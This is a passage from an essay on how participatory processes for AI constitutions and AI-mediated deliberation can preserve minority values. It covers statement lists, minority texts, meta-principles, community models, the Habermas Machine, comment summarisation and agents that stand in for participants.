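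The main drawback for minorities is that a group must be large enough to have a claim to a statement on the list. When Fish and colleagues tested a list of five statements about abortion on 100 people, a group needed 20 members to have a claim. The largest group with a complaint had five, who would have given the top rating to a statement that abortion should be a crime in all cases. A minority that makes up 2% of participants can be sure of a place only if the list has at least 50 statements.

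Boehmer and colleagues make this more flexible by limiting the total number of words instead of the number of statements. A statement then needs supporters in proportion to its length. The newcomers' "People should be able to get help without a relative seeing the question" has 13 words. If the town allows 130 words for 100 residents, the statement needs ten supporters, so the newcomers have just enough people to get it included if they all agree. "Protect users' privacy" would need only three. Small groups can therefore get vague statements included more easily than specific ones, but separate meetings have mostly produced specific ones.

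A representative list of statements also works poorly as a set of rules for a model. In an earlier trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 people said that one of the five statements captured their opinion "mostly" or "perfectly". But four of the five were about privacy and control over personal data, and largely repeated each other. On other subjects the statements may contradict each other, and the list includes no rule for choosing between them. It is more useful for deciding which concerns a developer has to address.

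### Writing the disagreement down

A constitution could also record disagreement. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose this for publicly developed national models, using Denmark as their example. They would mark every provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is settled if deliberation has produced a text without serious objections, and most provisions should be settled. A provision is underdetermined if the drafters deliberately leave a question open until somebody uses the model, for example because the answer depends on which country's law applies.

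A contested provision has a primary text and one or more minority texts. The minority texts have the same standing as the primary text, and each has a note saying who proposed it and why. For the town's chatbot, the primary text might be "Point out a language mistake if it could cause a misunderstanding", and the minority text "Do not comment on a user's language mistakes." Anyone can propose marking a provision as contested, but they have to show that the disagreement has survived informed deliberation, is about values rather than facts, and is held by a constituency, not just by individuals.

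It isn't obvious whether the newcomers could meet the last condition. The disagreement clearly follows social position, but most of the statement's supporters are long-time residents. The proposal doesn't specify how closely a view and a group have to match.

Beltoft and colleagues want the same people to draft both texts, because bad wording would make a minority text lose without anyone noticing why. They compare minority texts to judges' dissenting opinions, which later courts sometimes adopt. The record would also show whether one group's text is in the minority at every revision, which a constitution containing only the winning texts would not show.

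This helps a minority in the next round, but the chatbot has to do something in the meantime. Beltoft and colleagues leave that choice to the people who train and deploy it. The chatbot could present the range of views, follow the primary text unless a particular setting calls for the minority text, or refer the matter to a person. Presenting several views works well for a question about religion but not for language mistakes, because a chatbot can't explain the different views on correcting a user's mistake without drawing attention to it. If the primary text is the default, the minority text will mostly help people who know they can ask for it.

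Somebody also has to judge every claim that a provision is contested. Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. When hostile citizens flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, it granted only 46% of the genuine ones, averaged over all the levels of hostility tested. With no hostile citizens, it still granted only 82%. These figures depend on the researchers' assumptions, including a limit of 20 items per round, but a real committee would also have limited time, and a small group might wait a long time for its turn.

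### Putting some interests beyond a vote

States protect some minority interests by keeping those interests out of ordinary politics. In 1943, in a case brought by Jehovah's Witnesses, the US Supreme Court ruled that schools could not force children to salute the flag. It said that a bill of rights is meant to place certain subjects "beyond the reach of majorities". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites this ruling to argue that AI constitutions need a similar higher level of rules.

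The argument is that the principles used in Constitutional AI currently all have the same rank, like ordinary statutes. The proposal is to add "meta-principles" for weighing the others. It follows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that political decisions should mostly respect majority opinion, but much less, or not at all, when serious constitutional rights are at stake. The model would have to recognise that a request involves such a right and then give that right priority over ordinary principles.

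Suppose 80 of the town's residents vote to let family members see each other's questions, so they don't have to fill in the same form twice. If confidentiality ranks higher, the chatbot still won't show a son his mother's question about her debts unless she agrees, even if the newcomers are outvoted.

The newcomers do need to appeal to a right that other people already accept. Amending the US constitution requires agreement across most of society, partly so that many minorities have to approve, and adding a right to an AI constitution would presumably need broad support too. Privacy and freedom of religion have that support, but a right not to have one's grammar corrected does not. This may limit the newcomers less than it seems, because they could argue that their statement about relatives applies a right to privacy that everyone accepts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also suggests having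 people decide sample cases to show what a principle means, and a minority could supply cases that nobody else would think of.

The essay says it isn't clear how to build meta-principles into a model, and suggests starting with the simplest method, listing them with the other principles and marking them as special. A chatbot's user may also never learn whether the model identified a right at stake, whereas someone who loses a court case gets the judge's reasons and can often appeal.

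### A model for each community

When groups want incompatible things, each could have its own model. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which organised the 2023 consultation with Anthropic, tried this over a year and described the results in *Community Models*. Members of a community propose principles and vote on them on Polis, under the same kind of group-aware rule as in 2023. The model does not need retraining, because it checks each draft answer against the resulting constitution and revises the answer accordingly.

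Sri Lankan journalists used the method to write a constitution for a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English with local examples. Nigerian social media influencers wanted a model that would warn them about ethical problems and suggest local solutions before outside ones. The most distinctive constitution came from the Second Life Project, a community for people returning to society after long prison terms. Its members knew that therapists employed by parole departments can tell parole agents what clients say, so ordinary advice to talk to a therapist could put a person at risk. Their constitution requires the model to always recommend talking to a lawyer before contacting a parole officer.

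CIP thinks panels of outside experts were unlikely to identify this need, which seems right. A general population sample would probably have missed it too, since few participants would have had the experience and the rest would have had little reason to question the usual advice. But nobody asked the members individually first, so we can't tell whether they needed a joint process to identify it.

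All three communities completed their constitutions but often made little use of the models afterward. CIP thinks this is because most people use AI alone and can get what they want by asking an ordinary chatbot. Participants also tended to propose abstract values such as fairness before identifying anything concrete that existing models did badly. CIP now recommends starting from specific failures and using the method for systems that an institution imposes on many people, such as AI tutors in a school district or software that helps a hospital decide which patients to treat first.

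The main weakness of separate models is that a minority most needs influence over systems it can't avoid, and those systems usually serve everyone. For example, a model that warns former prisoners about parole officers does not change the software that the parole department uses. A town's separate chatbot for newcomers could also easily go unmaintained.

A setting within a shared system can avoid this problem for some values. If every user can switch comments on language mistakes on or off, the newcomers get what they want, and so does the one who likes corrections. Nobody has to register as a newcomer to use it. Settings don't help when one person's choice affects another, as when a son wants to see his mother's questions. Bergman and colleagues, who ran STELA, ask, without answering, whether developers should adapt models to the values of each place, on what scale, and how this would affect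 the models' legitimacy and safety.

### When a group's rule is the problem

A method that helps a minority keep its rules will also help it keep bad ones. After experts had checked STELA's rules against what participants said, Bergman and colleagues commissioned a second review of all the rules against legal standards, human rights principles and good practice in protecting users. They kept this review's suggestions out of the final 38 rules because it did not defer to participants' wishes. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the rules reflect what the researchers heard from participants rather than what the reviewers would have preferred.

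Bergman and colleagues write that these consultations revealed some tensions between the communities' rules and human rights or the law, but they don't say which rules. A conflict might arise from one published rule, in which Southeast Asian participants asked that the chatbot not use negative language about a group's culture or customs. If a girl of any background asked about a marriage her parents were forcing on her, a model that followed this rule literally could not tell her that the custom violates her rights. The participants presumably wanted to prevent contempt, so a small change in wording would probably satisfy everyone.

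Other conflicts between groups will be real. When groups' rules conflict, Bergman and colleagues suggest going back to the communities, deferring to other stakeholders, or both. They point out that people don't always have the most ethical preferences, and argue that deferring to experts, though less participatory, may be "a necessary corrective".

Expert review can discard useful knowledge. In the parole example, a reviewer who knew the standard safety advice might well have deleted a rule that discouraged people from confiding in a parole officer. The group's knowledge was valuable because it contradicted that advice. An expert who wants to remove a rule should therefore have to explain the objection to the group and hear its answer first. This takes more time, and it won't help when the law forbids what the group wants.

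A group's rule can also harm its own members. The statement about relatives gives each newcomer more control over their own affairs. But suppose that seven of the ten had instead wanted the chatbot to inform the head of the household about every request. That rule would give some newcomers power over others, and a count of support within the group would not show this. Recording the rule as the newcomers' minority text would make matters worse, because the three who objected would then be a minority in both their own group's document and the town's. In this case, an individual right would protect the dissenters better than any recognition of the group.

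### Who may overrule the result

In all these arrangements, the developer can still ignore what people said. Critics have long argued that such consultation is worse than useless because it makes decisions that were already made look legitimate. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) trace the problem to the 1920s, when Britain governed African colonies through local chiefs and presented this as participation, although the colonial government made the rules. They also quote the American planning scholar Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 ranked forms of participation on a "ladder" by how much power citizens gain. She wrote that participation without power lets those in charge "claim that all sides were considered" while only some sides benefit.

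This criticism is particularly serious for values that only one group holds, because developers are most likely to drop them. A company that has held a separate meeting with a minority can say that it listened to them, and can quote what they said to defend a model that ignores their values.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Work includes labelling images or solving picture puzzles on websites, often unpaid or unaware that this trains a model. Consultation means short projects in which designers ask people for their views. Justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. By this classification, STELA was a consultation, with fair pay of $75 an hour. Sloane and colleagues observe that when cities require workshops before approving a building project,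 the workshops can become performances whose recommendations experts ignore. They want organisers to design each consultation for its context and to give marginalised people a part in making the system. They doubt that companies can go much further, because justice takes long relationships, while a company profits by selling the same product everywhere.

Birhane and colleagues want more participation, provided that organisers are clear about whom it is supposed to serve. Three of them, including Gabriel, later worked on STELA. Beltoft and colleagues reply that asking for views without promising to act on them is not illegitimate in itself, as long as nobody presents it as shared power. They rate most of the public input in their own proposal as "tokenism" on Arnstein's ladder, and would add a committee with the authority to decide. They admit that their design can't eliminate the risk that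 this committee will ignore the public.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a six-level framework for checking what a company has promised.

| Level | What the public process does | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Decide everything |
| 1 | Gives advice when the company asks for it | Use or ignore the advice |
| 2 | Produces a finished decision that takes effect by default | Amend or veto it, but only by a procedure or criteria set beforehand |
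| 3 | Produces a binding decision | Refuse only what is not feasible |
| 4 | Also starts automatically, for instance before each new model | As at level 3 |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes happen | Nothing further within the agreed subject |

Ovadya and colleagues place the public's constitution for Anthropic at level 1, although Anthropic later used one of its clauses in training a model that it released. The consultation could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the statements, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt the result. Meta's public forums on AI are also at level 1. Its Oversight Board reviews decisions about individual posts on the company's platforms, and its rulings on them are binding, which puts them at level 4. But the board only advises on general policy, and it was not designed to represent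 the public.

A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company could bind itself to a bad decision if participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, or if somebody manipulates the process. They think organisations need practice with weaker forms first. That is a reasonable defence of advisory consultations for now, though a company could use it indefinitely. In a simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, when at least three-quarters of citizens were hostile, the constitution stayed almost free of harmful provisions if developers held 75% of the committee's seats, but failed completely if they held 25%. However, the simulation assumed that every developer acts in good faith, which critics of consultation doubt.

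The levels also measure how much power passes from a company to the public, and a minority may gain nothing from that. In a binding majority vote, the newcomers' statement about language mistakes would still lose, and a sympathetic company could no longer adopt it anyway. Level 2 leaves more room for such statements. Before the first meeting, the company could publish how it will treat a statement with strong support in only one group, and on what grounds experts may reject a rule. It could also promise that if it turns down a group's statement, it will give that group written reasons and a date for reconsidering it.

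## Language models as mediators and as stand-ins for participants

Language models can now do part of the staff work of holding separate meetings, reading thousands of comments and giving groups written reasons. They draft statements for a group to accept, summarise what people wrote, and sometimes take the place of the participants. A minority's view can get lost in a different way in each of these roles.

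### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The Habermas Machine is a system that Google DeepMind built to write statements that people with different opinions can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most groups had five members and covered three questions in about an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to each other. Like a mediator who sees each side in private, the machine collected their views and made a proposal. Each question went through the same steps:

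1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes a number of candidate group statements.
3. A second model, the "personalised reward model", predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The machine counts the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and returns the statements that do best.
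5. The participants rank these statements themselves, which decides the winner.
6. Each person writes a private critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. Finally, each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives the Schulze method as an example of how to count the votes. Under that method, a statement that most members rank first always wins. Suppose four of the town's long-time residents and one newcomer use the machine, and it predicts that three of the residents will rank the same statement first. The newcomer's predicted ranking then can't affect the result. She can still influence the candidate statements, because the first model reads her opinion,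 and she can criticise the winner. But when the researchers removed parts of the system to test their effects, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements.

### What the critiques changed

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants still preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length.

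The human mediators were not professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine is better than a skilled mediator. A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the mediators' statements, but saw no clear difference in whether they included the minority's view.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues then measured how much weight the statements gave to each side. A program placed every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", and the researchers estimated the weight $w$ that best fitted

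$$\text{statement}=w\times\text{minority opinions}+(1-w)\times\text{majority opinions}.$$

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their views a proportional weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, this moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, toward the minority's position. The researchers think that the first statement appeals to the majority, which gives the minority more to criticise. In a further experiment with 245 people, groups also preferred revisions that used their critiques to revisions that ignored them.

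This is good evidence that the machine doesn't just write down what most people want. However, "minority" here means the people who were outnumbered on a yes-or-no question in a group of about five, and they need not form a social group. The line also leaves out a lot. For example, a newcomer's request to get help without a relative seeing the question is neither for nor against the town's chatbot, so a statement could drop it without moving on the line.

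The process also changed opinions, more often in the majority's favour. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not increase when another 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions, so the mediation seems to have brought people together. The researchers found similar results in an online assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population. Some members of a minority may have changed position because they found the other side's reasons convincing, and others only because they learned that they were outnumbered, but the position ratings don't show which.

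### Criticism of machine mediation

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several critiques. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating, and that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing the training data, target and counting rule already means taking a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández also object that such technical solutions take the politics out of political conflicts, which is close to Mouffe's worry about apparent agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". The machine could write such statements, but it selects for those people will endorse, and people may well prefer a pleasant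 statement to an accurate account of their disagreement.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, object that when a model writes a consensus statement from its own reading of people's views, nobody can inspect or reproduce the decision. The Habermas Machine partly answers this objection because its counting rule is explicit, and organisers could change it to give minorities more influence. An earlier version was tested with several rules, from weighting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. But language models still write the candidate statements and predict how participants would rank them.

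Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that both the candidates and the predicted votes can be unfair. The machine did nothing to make its candidates diverse except exclude exact repeats, so a minority might have nothing worth voting for. The predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views, which would put the newcomers at a disadvantage even if every predicted vote counted equally. The machine also relies on people writing sincerely, and the same essay warns that repeated use may teach some of them to manipulate the result by misstating their opinions.

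The researchers also suggest including more people by dividing a thousand residents into 100 online tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then combine the statements ten at a time until only one remained. Nobody has tested this at scale, and the seating plan would matter a great deal. Suppose newcomers are 5% of the thousand. With random seating, a given table has about a two in a million chance of a newcomer majority, so a concern that only newcomers share could disappear in the first round. If the 50 newcomers sat together, they would fill five tables, and their concern would at least reach the second round.

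### Summaries of many comments

A consultation can produce far more text than a group statement could include. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarise such text. They collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping, refugees and health insurance. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary, partly on how well it reflected their view. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that scores a summary from the standpoint of any given opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

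The researchers put each of two questions to 1,000 new people and also asked them whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. All 18 models represented the people who said yes less well than the rest. The gap was up to 0.08 on the question about the Trump administration's tariffs and about 0.02 on the question about how AI had changed people's lives. Given how the researchers converted the ratings, a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on the raters' five-point scale.

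The researchers also had a program pick out unusual opinions on all ten questions. The average gap was 0.036 for these opinions, compared with 0.001 for opinions picked at random. The gap for unusual opinions only ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across models, so a better model would hardly have helped.

Some gap is unavoidable because a summary has to leave things out and an unusual opinion is unlike most others. The judging model's ratings also have a correlation of only about 0.5 with human ratings. All the summaries came from language models, so the study doesn't show whether a human writer would do better. It also measured minorities of opinion, so its results may not apply to a newcomer whose opinions on tariffs are ordinary.

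The scores rose as the number of comments grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. An organiser who recruits 1,000 people instead of 100 to catch rare concerns may therefore hear more such concerns without getting more of them into the summary.

The evidence is mixed on whether the order of comments affects a summary. Zhu and colleagues warn in their abstract that it may, but they found no consistent pattern when they tested two of the models on up to 1,000 comments. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), by contrast, reports a strong effect of speaking order in every model tested. The summaries represented early speakers best and, in most models, those in the middle of the debate worst. Changing the prompt made no significant difference, but summarising the debate in two stages seems to have weakened the advantage of speaking early. The results may differ because speeches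 in a debate are usually longer than survey comments and respond to each other. A cautious organiser can easily shuffle the comments and compare several summaries.

### Discussions without people

Some researchers have language models play all the participants. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 such discussions, each among five AI agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents ran on 11 configurations of leading models. Before and after each discussion, the agents rated statements about the topic and ranked policies, as the assemblies' human members had done.

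The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the agents' initial answers were only about a third as diverse as those of human groups, measured by the average distance between two members' answers. People's answers usually move closer together as they deliberate, whereas the agents' answers moved further apart. Giving the agents different personas did not reproduce the human pattern.

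Flechtner also tested whether the agents' policy preferences followed from their reasons, using an index that political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies:

$$\text{Deliberative Reason Index}=1-2\times\text{average of }|c-p|.$$

For each pair of members, the index compares $c$, the correlation between their ratings of the statements, with $p$, the correlation between their rankings of the policies. The index is 1 if $c$ equals $p$ for every pair, even in a group that disagrees sharply. It is 0 if $c$ is 0.8 and $p$ is 0.3 for every pair, which means that people who see the issue alike want rather different policies. Successful human deliberation usually raises the index. The agents' gains were small and mostly on practical rather than ethically contested questions, so a good transcript is weak evidence that agents have worked through a conflict of values.

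Personas cause a further problem when researchers use them to represent a minority. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) cites research, including work by Wang and colleagues in 2025, showing that models with personas make the members of a group too alike and can misportray whole identity groups. Simulated samples can match a group's average answer while losing much of the variation around it. In the town, nine of the ten newcomers want no comments on their language mistakes. A model that always gave the most likely answer for a newcomer would produce ten who want no comments. That is close to the real average, but it leaves out the one newcomer who might want corrections, so the simulated group would not discuss when a correction helps.

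Shao used agents to replay 100 recorded human group discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with a real participant's answer from before the discussion rather than an invented persona. The agents were not given the solution or what the participants went on to say.

About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, which made unanimity less likely, while the agents almost always posted. The fairest comparison therefore uses the 45 groups in which every human posted. Everyone ended with the same answer in 51% of these groups, compared with 85% of the simulated groups when the model answered directly and 96% when it reasoned first.

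Groups could agree fully on a wrong answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning version still reached full agreement in 99% of the groups, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

When the agents could not see each other's messages, agreement fell from 87% to 31% in the direct version, so these agents had largely been following each other. In the reasoning version, it fell only from 100% to 91%, apparently because copies of the same model reach the same conclusions independently. Simulated newcomers at their own table might escape pressure from simulated residents, but they would still be copies of the same model and could agree for that reason.

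Shao mainly tested one model, on a puzzle with a correct answer, although a second model also agreed too often. Shao notes that agents converged too little on a subjective task, which fits Flechtner's finding that agents moved apart on political topics. Researchers therefore can't correct simulated discussions just by subtracting a standard amount of agreement.

### Agents that speak for a real person

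In another approach, a person tells an AI agent what they want and the agent joins the discussion for them. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes one such system and argues that people's attention limits how much they can take part in AI-mediated discussions. An AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested the idea. In each task, a group divided a budget among four priorities for AI policy. On privacy, for example, these included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance. The 746 American participants each tried three processes in random order and rated them out of 10:

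| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person debated with four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An agent interviewed the person, then debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion on a satisfaction questionnaire, and 82% on a measure of fairness. The same calculation gives lower figures on other measures, about 58% for the ratings in the table and 40% for ratings that people gave during each process.

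The study can't show whether agents could replace a discussion among people, because even the direct discussion included no other humans. Participants were evenly split when asked to choose between being represented by an agent and talking with other humans. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Race and ethnicity did not clearly predict which process people preferred, but the researchers didn't separately test whether minority views influenced the budgets.

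The researchers tested what gives an agent influence in 5,947 discussions among agents representing invented people. They measured influence by the overlap between the budget a person wanted and the one the group chose. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the overlap is 80%. People got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 gained the most for the people they represented, and those running on Mistral Large gained the least. A newcomer who asks for a polite, brief agent, or who has access only to a weaker model, could lose influence without knowing it.

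The researchers chose budgets because open-ended discussions had produced too little conflict. In 1,000 earlier trials, agents drafted policies on how to govern swarms of AI agents, and they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. A text that satisfies everybody so quickly could easily leave out a minority's concern.

In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) oppose handing the discussion over to AI at all. They want AI to help people find information, express their views and understand others, because people have to take part themselves to change their minds and justify themselves to others. The experiment by Anthis and colleagues modestly supports this view. Participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after their agent had spoken for them.

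### Whether a simulated minority could find a new value

None of these studies simulated a minority's separate meeting and compared it with a real one. Such a simulation could still be useful, because a model can suggest a value that the organisers overlooked if people have written about it, and can apply old ideas to new cases. In the trials on AI swarms, for example, agents proposed protecting AI agents that report others' misconduct, as whistleblower laws protect human workers. A simulation might also produce the newcomers' statement about relatives, since people have written about children who interpret for their parents.

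Experiences that nobody has yet put into words are harder for a model to simulate. Suppose a model trained only on texts from before 1975 were asked to play the women at Cornell who met to discuss Carmita Wood's case. It might have combined scattered accounts of women leaving their jobs into a complaint much like sexual harassment. But it could also have produced dozens of other plausible complaints, and nothing in its output would have shown which ones the women really had, which they learned by comparing their own stories.

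A simulation could therefore produce a value that appears in neither its prompts nor its training data, but that value would be a guess until people from the group confirmed that they hold it. These guesses may be worst where a group's knowledge contradicts the usual advice. A simulated former prisoner would probably recommend talking to a therapist, as ordinary chatbots do, unless the training data mentioned that the therapist might report to a parole agent.

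The town could test the method with little extra work. Before the newcomers meet, it could run simulated newcomers' tables and seal the resulting list of concerns. The newcomers should see that list only after they have met and written their own, because it might influence what they say. The town would then count how many of the newcomers' concerns were on the simulated list and how many of the simulated concerns the newcomers rejected. The second count matters because a model can generate hundreds of guesses, and a long enough list will contain most real concerns by luck.

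### Checks by people

Organisers have mostly relied on a human vote at the end. Users of the Habermas Machine rank its statements, and the peacebuilders' dialogue ended with a vote by all participants. These votes help guard against a model that predicts people's preferences badly, but they protect a minority less well, because four members of a group of five can approve a statement that leaves out the fifth member's concern. Lazar and Manuali also criticise developers who rely on participants to approve a summary afterwards. They argue that a summary usually helps one side, and that if its accuracy is easy to challenge, the other side has a reason to reject it.

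Members of the group can catch errors by reviewing the drafts before the vote. In the peacebuilders' dialogue, native speakers compared the model's drafts with the original answers. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest going further, though so far these are only proposals. The machine could show participants its predictions of how they will rank the statements, so that they can correct them, or generate a question when it is uncertain. Human facilitators could also edit its drafts.

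The judging model that Zhu and colleagues trained scores a summary against one comment in about 0.03 seconds, which could make review practical in a large consultation. The town could use it to find the comments that a summary represents worst and ask the people who wrote them what is missing. Because the model's scores have a correlation of only about 0.5 with human ratings, the town would miss some of these comments, so the newcomers should also get to read the whole summary before anyone votes on it.
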